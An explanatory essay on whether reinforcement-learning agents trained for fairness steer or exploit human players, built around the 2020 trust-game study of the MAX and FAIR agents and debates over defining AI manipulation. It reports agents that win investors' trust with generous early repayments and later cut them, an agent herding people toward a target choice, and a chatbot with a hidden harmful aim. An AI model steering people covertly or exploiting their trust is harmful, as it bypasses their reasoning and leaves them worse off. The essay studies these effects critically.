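# Fairness Objectives and the Steering of People by Trained Agents

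## The question and the games used to study it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for them (the reward) and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. The reward can be the agent's own profit or a measure of fairness. An agent rewarded for fairness that deals with the same person repeatedly might still learn to steer that person, which means choosing its actions for their predicted effect on what the person does later. If it does, a further question is whether the fair result makes the steering acceptable.

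In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an agent to play a ten-round investment game with a person. In each round the person gets 20 units of money and may send any part of it to the agent. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the agent decides how much to give back. The agent's reward is zero for the first nine rounds, whatever it does. After the tenth, its reward is minus the gap between the two players' total earnings, so its own earnings matter only relative to the person's. If the person finishes with 260 units and the agent with 240, the reward is −20. If both finish with 250, it is 0, the best possible score.

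An objective like this could license the agent to steer people in two senses, which call for different evidence. In the first sense, steering is licensed if it doesn't lower the agent's score, and it is actively rewarded if it raises the score. We can check this using the reward formula and data on how people respond. In the second sense, steering is ethically permissible if the person has no good complaint against it, which depends on what they knew and agreed to, and on how they would have fared without it.

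Answering the question in one sense does not answer it in the other. The reward above contains a term for the gap between two totals but none for how the agent closed it. A repayment that the agent picks to build up the person's trust therefore scores the same as one that splits the round evenly, provided the final gap is the same. The formula does not settle whether anyone may treat a person that way. Conversely, a designer could write a reward that penalises all influence on the person, including influence that nobody would object to, such as an openly announced offer to repay generously.

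### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) designed the original game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* to see whether strangers trust one another when nothing protects them. Two people each had $10. The first could pass any amount to the second, the experimenters tripled it, and the second could return any amount. Each pair played once and anonymously, so nobody could build a reputation, hold the other to a contract or threaten punishment. If both players care only about their own money, the second should keep everything, and the first, expecting this, should pass nothing.

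In the experiment, however, 30 of the 32 first movers sent money, and the average was $5.16, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online handbook page on the experiment. Of the 28 second movers whose partner had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and another 12 returned more than the partner had sent. First movers lost an average of about 50 cents. In a second treatment, the players first read a summary of what the earlier group had done, and first movers gained an average of $1.10.

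Trusting a stranger once roughly breaks even on average. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) cites a survey of the experiments that puts the monetary return to trust at around zero. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports averages that imply a slightly higher return. First movers send about half of their money and get back roughly 37% of the tripled amount. Because the amount sent is tripled, a repayment of one third exactly covers what the sender gave up, and 37% leaves a gain of about 11% on the amount sent.

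The ten-round version came later. King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues (2005), in *Getting to Know You*, had the same two people play ten times in fixed roles, on the grounds that dealings that matter are seldom one-off and that repetition lets each player form a picture of the other. The sender is now the investor and the receiver the trustee, and the investor gets a fresh 20 units every round. If the investor sends *I* and the trustee returns *R*, the payoffs for the round, as Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, write them, are:

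- investor: 20 − *I* + *R*
- trustee: 3*I* − *R*

The two payoffs add up to 20 + 2*I*, so the investor's decision sets the total, anywhere from 20 to 60 units. The trustee only divides the 3*I* units that arrive. Researchers usually describe the trustee's choice by the repayment fraction, *R* divided by 3*I*. If the investor sends 10 and gets 10 back (a repayment fraction of one third), both end the round with 20. An investor who sends nothing also ends with 20, but the trustee has nothing and no move to make. The investor's outside option is therefore 200 units, the amount collected by never taking part over ten rounds. Equal payoffs can leave the investor worse off than not taking part. If the investor sends 5 and the trustee returns nothing, both end the round with 15, and the investor has 5 units less than if they had sent nothing.

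In practice, investors send a good deal, averaging about half of their 20 units in the 93 pairs that Hula and colleagues analysed in 2018. *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust* used a scripted trustee whose "normal" behaviour was to repay 34% to 44% of the tripled sum, because earlier studies had found human trustees in that range. This returned the investor's stake plus a modest profit. Players also respond to each other's last move. Across the 48 pairs in *Getting to Know You*, the best predictor of whether a player would trust more or less was how the partner had just reciprocated.

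Trust can collapse quickly. In one game that Hula and colleagues describe, the trustee, a patient with borderline personality disorder, repaid poorly in round three, and the investor sent nothing in round four. The same happened in rounds six and seven. A generous repayment in round eight coaxed the investor into investing again, but only a little, and in round ten the trustee kept everything.

### Why the last round matters

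Theory predicts that final move for a selfish trustee. Round ten has no later investment to protect, so a trustee out for profit repays nothing. An investor who foresees this sends nothing in round ten. Round nine then becomes the last round that matters, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier round. Two selfish players who reason all the way through therefore exchange nothing in any of the ten rounds, just as they would in a single-round game.

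Few people play like that. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, note that many trustees still return an even split in round ten, which they model as inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. But in their simulations, investors who plan far ahead cut their offers as the end of the game approaches, even with a fair-minded partner, because they cannot rule out that the partner has been fair only while it was profitable. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced players trusted much less when they knew the number of rounds than when the game had no fixed end.

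For a trustee rewarded for equal totals, the last round is the final chance to even them out, and the trustee can do so only if the investor has sent enough to divide.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Much of the wider research on agents that influence other players uses two other games. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Zheng and colleagues use, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 + *b* and the partner loses *b*. If *b* = 0.2, a player who defects gets 1.2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.2 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the game is repeated, each player can respond to the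 other's last move, and cooperating can then be the better choice for a player who cares about later rounds. If the players know which round is last, the unravelling argument applies again.

The public goods game extends the conflict to a group. Each of *n* players puts an amount between 0 and 1 into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor *r*, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who put in nothing. With four players and *r* = 2, a player gets back only half a unit for each unit contributed. If all four contribute fully, each gains 1. If one contributes nothing, that player gains 1.5 and the other three gain 0.5 each. When the group plays repeatedly, one member's contribution can raise or lower what the others put in next time.

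### How a reward for the whole game favours influence

An agent's policy is its rule for acting: for every situation it might face, the policy gives the probability of each available action. In the trust game the situation includes the history of investments and repayments so far. One complete game is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in it is the return:

*G* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₁₀

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Some versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and setting γ to 1 makes all rounds count equally.

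Q-learning is a common method, and Dezfouli and colleagues used a neural-network form of it for their trust-game agents. The program keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the return it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves that estimate some way towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

which is the reward it has just received plus the best return it expects from the next situation, *s*′. Influence enters through *s*′. A repayment changes what the investor is likely to send next, which changes what the next situation is worth, and so it changes the estimated value of the repayment. No programmer has to tell the agent to win the person's trust.

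Suppose a profit-seeking trustee has two rounds left and holds 30 units because the investor has just sent 10. The investor will send all 20 next time if the trustee returns half the money, and nothing if it returns none. If the trustee counts only the current round, it keeps the 30 and receives nothing more. If it counts both rounds, it returns 15, receives 60 in the last round and keeps it all, for a total of 75.

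The example depends on the investor's reaction. Hula and colleagues proved in 2015 that if a trustee's actions cannot change how the investor will behave, the trustee gains nothing by planning ahead. Their proof covers players whose payoffs arrive round by round. A reward for equal totals adds another reason to plan ahead, because a gap from round two remains until a later repayment offsets it, and an agent could plan that repayment without trying to change the person's behavior. Planning ahead therefore does not by itself show that a fair agent is steering someone.

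The same simulations give some reason to expect fair-minded players to steer others too. "Coaxing" means returning more than the fair split to draw larger investments. Self-interested trustees coaxed investors and later exploited their trust. Trustees with a strong dislike of inequality also coaxed if they modeled the investor as learning about them. Fair-minded trustees without such a model repaid too little to get cooperation going. Self-interested trustees that planned only two rounds ahead began to exploit too early and built much less trust than those that planned seven rounds ahead. The researchers assigned these simulated players their preferences, so the result shows what such preferences can produce but not how often real people have them.

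### Why agents train on simulated people

Learning by trial and error takes a great many trials, so Dezfouli and colleagues judged it unfeasible to train their agents directly on human players, who are slow and would have been needed in very large numbers. For the trust game, they tried 18 combinations of training settings, ran each for up to a million training iterations, and scored the resulting agents on 15,000 simulated games at a time. Their human training data for this game came from 232 people.

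They used those data to build a learner model, a neural network that predicts from the history of a game how likely the person is to make each possible next investment. The 232 people had played with a trustee whose repayments were random. (The article says "random investor", but the people were the investors, and the online demonstration linked in Dezfouli and colleagues' supplement has random repayments.) People generally invested more after a higher repayment, and since the repayments did not depend on anything the person had done, this is good evidence that repayments affect later investment. The researchers then froze the network's weights and let the agent play against it. The network's running memory of the game still changed from round to round, so the simulated investor kept reacting to the agent.

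Computer players built from human records predate the 2020 study. *Biosensor Approach to Psychopathology Classification* (Koshelev, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2010) used a trustee program that looked at the last three investments and repayments, found the six most similar moments in a database of human games, and copied one of the six responses at random. That program imitated human trustees without optimising any objective. In the 2020 study, the imitation takes the place of the human player, and a second program searches for ways to steer its choices.

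Simulation also means that people don't have to play against partly trained agents. But the agent learns how the model responds, and the model is based only on the kind of play in its data. A trained agent may produce runs of repayments that random play almost never does, and the model's predictions for those runs can be badly wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their network small to limit this error. An agent can still learn a policy that steers the simulated investor but has little effect on a real one, so they also tested their agents on new human players.

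## What steering is and when it becomes exploitation

Influence is any effect of one party's actions on another party's later choices, whether or not anyone planned it. In Dezfouli and colleagues' training data, for example, the trustee's repayments were random but still changed what the investor did next.

Steering is narrower, since it covers only actions chosen for their predicted effect. A trustee who offers to return half of whatever the investor sends, and then does so, is steering, because the offer is meant to bring in larger investments. But the investor knows what the trustee wants and can see each round whether the offer still holds, so few people would call this manipulation.

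Manipulation is influence that is covert or deceptive, or that bypasses a person's reasoning, whether or not it harms them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, because patients seem more likely to accept an operation described that way. Even if this is manipulation, a patient who needed the operation may be much better off for it.

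Exploitation is steering that works through a person's predictable errors or misplaced trust and leaves them worse off than a stated baseline. It would be exploitation if the surgeon used the same framing to sell a useless operation. The word need not imply a moral judgment, and whether a particular case is wrong takes a separate argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in the opponent's defence. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, describes exploiting people as taking advantage of a vulnerability, and argues that this is not wrong by definition.

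### What steering is worth to the agent

The non-steering baseline is the policy a trustee would follow if it treated the investor's future choices as something to plan around but not to change. Comparing this baseline with the best policy overall shows how much the trustee can gain by steering.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes learning from steering on online platforms. A video site can learn from past viewing to predict what people will watch. It can also steer viewers towards habits that are easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues worked with prediction errors but note that the distinction applies to other objectives too.

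For an agent that maximises a return, let *J*(φ, π) be the expected return of policy π when the person chooses as they would have done facing some reference policy φ. In reality the person faces π, so the return the agent actually gets is *J*(π, π). Then:

- the non-steering policy π₀ maximises *J*(φ, π), which keeps the person's choices fixed
- the steering policy π* maximises *J*(π, π), which lets the person react
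- the value of steering is *V* = *J*(π*, π*) − *J*(π₀, π₀)

Both terms of *V* use the person's real reactions. *V* can't be negative, because π* is by definition the best policy against those reactions. In the earlier two-round example, the profit-seeking trustee ends with 75 units instead of 30 by allowing for the investor's reaction, so steering is worth 45 units. If people do not react, the two policies are the same. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the underlying framework, shows this for prediction.

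The result can depend on the reference policy φ. Investors who have met a generous trustee send more than investors who have met a mean one, so the agent plans around different investments in each case. Anyone who reports a value for steering should therefore name the reference policy.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain from steering. They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm could cause. If small changes in the data cause only small changes in the prediction error, the gain is at most a constant times this power. A firm that can't change people's behaviour is like a small seller who has to accept the market price. In their model of a market, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to individuals has the most power, and outside options reduce a firm's power. In the trust game, the trustee is likewise the investor's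 only partner and can respond to each investor individually, but the investor always has the outside option of sending nothing.

A positive *V* gives an agent an incentive to steer, but the agent may not act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that limited data or too little training can stop a program from finding the better policy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warns that changing the training method can reveal it.

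Steering is also possible when *V* is zero. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that earns one point whenever the user watches. The user will watch whether it shows their favourite genre or addictive content, so both policies score the same. The reward therefore gives the program no reason to choose or avoid the addictive content.

Ward and colleagues also offer a test for telling an intended effect from a side effect. An agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for it, were that action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he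 intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

A profit-seeking trustee who returns half of the tripled investment is steering the investor, because they would keep everything if the investor were certain to send 20 units next time regardless. A trustee who likes even splits would still return half in that case, so the investor's growing trust is a side effect. An outsider can apply this test by watching behaviour, but Ward and colleagues show that the result matches the agent's own reasons only if the agent reliably adapts in the best way when circumstances change.

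An agent with no incentive to steer people may still influence them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose scoring each action as if a sensitive part of the world, such as a user's preferences, had developed as it would under a default action. The agent then gains nothing by changing those preferences, though its recommendations may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method safe only where such accidental effects are unlikely to do harm.

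### The dispute over defining AI manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and the problems with each, but they do not settle on one definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation as a process in which the manipulator deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information.

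It is awkward to say that a program acts deliberately. Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent as long as we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Without a requirement of intent, a random move during training that happens to mislead someone could count as manipulation. But applying that requirement means measuring intent, and researchers do not agree on how to do that. Some philosophers have a weaker requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want while being reckless about the means.

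*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring a system's intent from its designers, its users, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, but concedes that this gets harder when the system acts autonomously. The choice among these sources matters for a trust-game agent. Training selects the agent's repayments for their effect on the final reward, which comes close to intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. But a designer who wanted equal earnings may not have intended to mislead an investor, so any charge against that designer would have to rest on what they should have foreseen.

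Researchers disagree more sharply about covertness. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as only a rough indicator of manipulation, because guilt trips can manipulate people openly. Nagging and peer pressure can do the same. None of these fits the definition of coercion that Carroll and colleagues cite, in which the coercer leaves the target with only one acceptable option. Covertness therefore seems common in manipulation but not necessary for it.

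Newer work on language models still treats covertness as part of manipulation. *CogManip* (2026) defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines it as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. Under this second definition, flattery that the user notices can still count as manipulation if they don't know its purpose.

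In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw labels exposing its tactics and incentives shifted their beliefs towards that aim 78% less than the others did. Concealment probably explains much of the chatbot's influence, but the labels also described the possible harm, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ending the concealment from the effect of the warning. In the trust game, the investor sees every repayment but may know nothing about the objective behind it, so the agent's influence could still be covert in Smith and colleagues' sense.

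Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm to a person's decision process from harmful outcomes. They argue that manipulation always harms the process, but that the outcome is harmful only if the attempt works and the result goes against the person's interests. They contrast this with the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *CogManip*'s definition does not require harm.

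Carroll and colleagues see problems both with including harm in the definition of manipulation and with leaving it out. Some researchers leave it out by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would cover a program that learns which order of maths exercises teaches best, even though the program would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. Including harm requires deciding which changes are bad and what to compare them with.

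Across nine DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it changed beliefs or behaviour. Counting tactics would therefore be a poor way to estimate the damage, which is a practical reason to keep process and outcome apart.

### Three baselines for exploitation

A person can gain from a deal and still end up worse off than they should have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on exploitation gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water may save the hiker's life, but it would have done so at a fair price too. When one party steers another, the steered party's outcome can be compared with at least three alternatives: their outside option if there were no deal, what would have happened without the steering, and what an informed person would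 have chosen.

Suppose a coffee subscription is worth $12 a month to a customer. The shop charges $2 for the first month and $15 a month after that, expecting people to forget to cancel. She forgets, and cancels only after the third month. She has paid $32 for coffee worth $36 to her, a gain of $4. The comparisons come out as follows:

| Baseline | What would have happened | Her gain | Her result against it |
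|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | She never subscribes | $0 | $4 better off |
| Non-steering baseline | The shop ignores the effect of the first price on later orders and, let us say, charges $10 each month | $6 | $2 worse off |
| Informed choice | She knows that the price will rise and that she will forget, so she cancels after one month | $10 | $6 worse off |

The shop has exploited her by the last two standards but not by the first. If the non-steering price had been $11, she would have gained $3 at that price, and the shop would have exploited her only by the informed-choice baseline.

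The outside option, 200 units in the trust game, is usually the easiest baseline to establish. It resembles a test by the economist John Roemer, who counted a group as exploited if, among other conditions, its members would do better by withdrawing from society with their own possessions. The baseline is weak when a person is desperate, because almost any deal beats their outside option. It also doesn't identify the cause of a loss, since an investor can end below 200 when the trustee repays at random.

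The non-steering baseline isolates the effect of steering, but the baseline depends on the agent's objective. A selfish trustee who doesn't steer keeps everything from the first round onward. An investor may do better than that with a steering trustee who coaxes them for nine rounds and cheats them in the tenth. Judged against this baseline, the investor would have no grounds for complaint, which seems an odd conclusion.

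Informed choice comes closest to the idea of misplaced trust, but someone has to decide what the informed person is assumed to know. A customer who knows the renewal price but not how forgetful she is might still subscribe and forget to cancel. A fully informed customer could also take advantage of the seller by getting a month of coffee for $2 and then leaving, and someone who misses that chance has little to complain about.

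The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a more even-handed standard, the price in a hypothetical competitive market without information gaps or undue pressure, where neither party takes special unfair advantage of the other. Critics reply that profiting from superior knowledge is often fair, as when universities charge tuition. So an agent does not exploit a person merely by understanding them better than they understand it.

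### Whether an agent that takes no profit can exploit anyone

Most philosophers hold that an exploiter must benefit. On this view, verbal abuse of medical students is not exploitation because it benefits nobody, but long hours for low pay may exploit hospital interns because hospitals or patients gain. An agent's reward is only a score, and nobody is paid when it rises.

But an agent that isn't trained for profit can still earn money. If a trustee rewarded for equal totals succeeds, it ends with about half of the combined earnings, and in a commercial setting somebody would own that half. As with the interns, someone can gain from exploitation that another party carries out.

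Suppose instead that nobody keeps the agent's share. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* collects sixteen definitions, which differ on whether an exploiter must gain. Joel Feinberg's requires a profit or gain, while Allen Buchanan's also covers using someone harmfully "for the sake of one's own ends", which need not be financial. If a campaigner tricks a pensioner into giving her savings to the poor, it seems natural to say he exploited her, even though he keeps none of the money. Equal earnings could likewise be an end for the agent, or at least for the people who chose its reward.

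This is why the earlier definition of exploitation does not require a gain. The person loses just as much whatever the term, so readers who find this use of "exploitation" too broad can call it harmful steering instead.

### Hard cases

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It influences partners, who often learn to cooperate with it. By Ward and colleagues' test, a short program that copies moves does not steer, because it makes no predictions and would go on copying even if the partner were certain to cooperate. But a selfish player who picks tit-for-tat because it rewards the partner for cooperating does steer. If the partner were certain to cooperate, that player would defect and score 1.2 each round instead of 1. Neither case involves much manipulation or exploitation, since the partner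 can work out the rule within a few rounds and tit-for-tat never scores more than its partner overall.

A teacher who praises a pupil's early effort to keep the pupil working is also steering. If the praise is sincere, it gives the pupil accurate information. If the teacher calls weak work excellent, the pupil forms a false belief. This is manipulation even if the pupil learns more as a result. It becomes exploitation only if the pupil ends up worse off, for example by choosing a career because of the false praise.

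The coffee shop's introductory price is steering however the shop presents it. Suppose the shop prints the later price beside the introductory one and sends a reminder before each renewal. A customer who stays because she likes the coffee has made no mistake for the shop to take advantage of, so this isn't exploitation, even if an informed bargain-hunter would have left after a month. A shop that hides the cancel button, by contrast, depends on customers failing to leave. Carroll and colleagues class such "roach motel" subscriptions, which are easy to start and hard to cancel, as deceptive design.

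The broken promise is a harder case. A man borrows $10 from his sister and promises to repay it the next day, but he keeps the money to teach her not to lend so freely. The promise was deceptive and steered her through misplaced trust. By the next day, she is $10 worse off than if she had refused. A month later, she refuses to lend a stranger $50, which she would once have lent and never got back. Over the month, she is $40 better off than she would have been without the lesson.

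Whether her brother exploited her depends on the period we consider as well as the baseline. He did if we consider only the first day, but not if we consider the whole month and count avoiding the later loss as a benefit of his deception. She could not have agreed to this particular lesson beforehand, because knowing the plan would have spoiled it.

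## A trust-game agent rewarded for equal earnings

Dezfouli and colleagues trained programs to find weak points in human decision-making. They call such a program an adversary, even when its objective is harmless. For the trust game, they trained two adversaries to play the trustee. MAX was rewarded for making money for itself, and FAIR for evening out the two players' total earnings. The training method was otherwise the same, so any large difference in how the two agents treated people most likely comes from the reward.

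### From human games to a trained trustee

The work began with the 232 people who played against random repayments. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid each person 40 cents for taking part and one cent for every unit earned, so someone who never invested would have made $2.40. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reused the 2020 data, also describes the trustee, not the investor, as the random player.

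A trustee that repays at random is generous, returning on average half of the tripled sum, or 1.5 units for every unit sent. Investing was therefore usually profitable for this group, which also served as the comparison for the two trained agents.

The second step was to fit the learner model. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from one round to the next. The memory consists of just three numbers, which the network updates after each round using the latest investment and what came back. From these it calculates how likely the next investment is to fall in each of five ranges: 0–4, 5–8, 9–12, 13–16 and 17–20 units. Training adjusts the network's weights, Θ, to minimise

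*L*(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

Here πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability that the network gave to the investment person *n* made in round *t*. The loss is small when the network gave high probabilities to people's actual choices. The researchers tried memories of 3, 5, 8 and 10 numbers, repeatedly fitting the network to nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. A memory of 3 numbers worked best, perhaps because larger networks memorised quirks of a sample of only 2,320 rounds.

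The third step was to train the trustee, a second neural network, by Q-learning. The trustee could repay 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Its inputs were the learner model's three memory numbers, the model's five probabilities, the investment just made and the round number. During training it usually chose the repayment with the highest estimated value, but it chose at random in 1%, 10% or 20% of moves, depending on the settings, so that it could discover better options.

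Finally, the researchers tested the finished agents on new people, 155 with FAIR and 209 with MAX. These people now chose the investments instead of the learner model, which followed each person's choices, updated its memory and passed the result to the trustee. The trustee therefore reacted to each person individually, although neither network was still learning.

### The two rewards

If the person invests *I*ₜ in round *t* and the trustee repays *R*ₜ, MAX's reward for that round is what it earned:

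*r*ₜ = 3*I*ₜ − *R*ₜ

FAIR's only non-zero reward comes in round ten:

*r*₁₀ = −| Σ(3*I*ₜ − *R*ₜ) − Σ(20 − *I*ₜ + *R*ₜ) |

Both sums run over all ten rounds. Because of the absolute value, a gap in the person's favour reduces the agent's reward as much as an equal gap in the agent's favour.

Q-learning estimates an action's value partly from the situation it leads to, so this final reward can still affect the first repayment. A generous first repayment gets a high estimate if games that begin that way tend to end with equal earnings.

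FAIR's reward depends on the two running totals, but the researchers did not include them in the agent's inputs. The agent had to infer the gap between them from the learner model's memory, whose purpose is to predict investments. It could also repay only in steps of a quarter, while an even split of a round in which the person sends 10 units requires a repayment of one third. Both restrictions make it hard to correct an early imbalance precisely in the last rounds. An agent that was given the totals might need less influence over the person to equalize them, so the objective may require less steering than FAIR used.

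### What the agents did to people

Both agents moved the results in the intended direction. MAX earned more than FAIR or the random trustee, and FAIR finished with a smaller earnings gap than either of the others (P < 0.001 for these comparisons). Both agents did slightly worse with people than with the learner model. Dezfouli and colleagues think this may be partly because their training and test participants came from different pools.

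They report using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is meant for paired measurements. But they were comparing separate groups of different sizes, which researchers usually do with the rank-sum test, as they did elsewhere in the article. They may have only misnamed the test, and this matters less than the missing effect sizes. The article charts the players' earnings without giving the figures, though the researchers deposited anonymised data on GitHub.

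Zhang and colleagues report that MAX earned 273 units from its human investors. They give no totals for FAIR in their text but describe a "win-win", with high earnings on both sides and a small gap between them. In the 2020 supplement, Dezfouli and colleagues plot the simulated earnings of MAX agents trained with different settings on a scale from 260 to 300 units. The scale for FAIR's earnings gap runs up to 125 units, so some versions of FAIR apparently left a large gap. The researchers compared the versions in simulation to choose which one to test on people.

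People may have earned less playing against MAX than the 200 units they could have had by never investing. The two players' totals always add up to 200 plus twice the amount invested. If MAX, as trustee, took 273 units, people finished below 200 unless they invested more than 136.5 units in total, or nearly 14 per round. At the 10 units per round typical of human investors, they would have finished with 127. Zhang and colleagues describe investments against MAX as relatively high, so the real loss was probably smaller, if there was one.

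MAX opened with high repayments and then cut them sharply. When someone sent only about 4 units in an early round, it returned up to 75% of the tripled sum to encourage larger transfers. In the last round it repaid nothing, as theory predicts for a selfish trustee.

FAIR repaid more overall, and people's investments rose over the course of the game. Its repayments depended on how much the person invested. For investments of around 10 units, it returned about 30% of the tripled sum, which left each player with roughly 20 units for the round. For investments below 5 units, no repayment can equalize the players' earnings. FAIR made high repayments on these in early rounds, much as MAX did, but later repaid in proportion to the investment. Zhang and colleagues, who examined the same games, report that FAIR's repayment rate fell from the third round onward and that people kept investing anyway.

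### Was the fair agent steering?

Dezfouli and colleagues think FAIR was guiding people towards high investments, which are easier to split evenly. They argue that if it had been balancing each round separately, it would have used the same strategy in every round, but its strategy changed between rounds.

The argument is incomplete, because an agent that was only correcting an earlier gap would also treat rounds differently. FAIR's response to small early investments is better evidence. Suppose a person sends 4 units in round one, so that the trustee receives 12. If the trustee returns nothing, the person ends the round with 16 units and the trustee with 12. If it returns half, the person has 22 and the trustee has 6, a gap of 16 units instead of 4. An agent rewarded only for equality has no reason to return half unless it expects a later benefit, and in the data it learned from, people usually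 sent more after a high repayment.

Another possibility is that the agent learned to open generously by accident. If it expected large investments later whatever it did, it could overpay at first and recover the difference afterwards without losing reward. This seems less likely than steering, but the experiment can't rule it out because it included no fair trustee that did not steer. The researchers could have made one by training a third agent for equal totals against investments that did not react to its repayments, such as sequences replayed from earlier games. If that agent had also opened generously, the opening would not be evidence of steering. If it had not, the difference between the two agents' final earnings gaps would have shown how much steering helped to equalize earnings.

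It's also unclear how much FAIR changed people's behavior. Investments may have risen because generous repayments won people's trust, but they might have risen somewhat with any trustee that repaid reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues also write that MAX kept investments higher than FAIR or the random trustee did.

### Did it exploit anyone?

The study doesn't show that it did, because the article establishes neither a loss to the people who played FAIR nor any misplaced trust.

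The results are mixed when compared with the outside option of never investing. Someone who settled at 10 units per round and got back 30% of the tripled sum received 9 units, slightly less than they had sent. If totals are exactly equal, a person earns more than by never investing only if they send more than half of their money on average. Zhang and colleagues' description of high earnings suggests that the average person did. Some people may still have lost, but neither article's text reports how many in the FAIR group finished below 200 units. That number should be easy to count from the deposited data.

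FAIR's smaller earnings gap doesn't show whether people were better off with it than with the random trustee. Suppose people invest 10 units per round on average. Because a random trustee returns half of what it receives, they finish with about 250 units and the trustee with 150. If a fair agent closes that gap without changing the investments, both finish with 200, so people earn 50 units less than with the random trustee. They would have to invest 15 units per round to finish with 250 when earnings are equal.

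We know even less about misplaced trust. Dezfouli and colleagues do not report asking participants what they expected, whether they felt misled, or whether they would have played differently had they known the agent's objective. The article also does not describe what participants believed about the trustee, including whether they thought it was a person. Someone who saw generous early repayments might have expected them to continue. But sending more to a partner who has repaid well is sensible, and it can be profitable even if the repayment rate later falls. For example, a person who sends all 20 units and gets back half of the tripled sum ends the round with 30.

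CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where two of the three researchers worked, announced that across the three experiments the machine had "identified and targeted vulnerabilities in people's decision-making". That is a reasonable description of MAX, but the only evidence of a vulnerability in FAIR's case is that people respond to good treatment. CSIRO also said the method could produce non-adversarial behaviour and build trust.

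The stakes were also small, with a difference of 50 units worth only 50 cents. People might send less, or watch a falling repayment rate more closely, if their savings were at stake.

### The method in simpler tasks

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested their method on two tasks that involve no sharing. In one, the bandit task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times and earns a cent whenever the chosen square carries a reward. Before each choice, the agent decides which squares, if any, will carry a reward, and it must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game. Its objective is to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

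The researchers fitted a learner model to earlier data from 484 people and tested the resulting agent on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time. Simulated players chose it 76.4% of the time. In simulation, the agent first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once a player had settled on it, the agent used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing that square. If the player strayed, the agent briefly rewarded the target more often.

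The agent's tactics worked well only on the kind of player it had trained against. An agent trained against the human learner model got a simple Q-learning program to choose the target 55.2% of the time, while an agent trained against that program reached 73.4%. This second agent reached 58.1% against the human learner model. An agent's ability to steer people therefore depends heavily on how well its model represents them.

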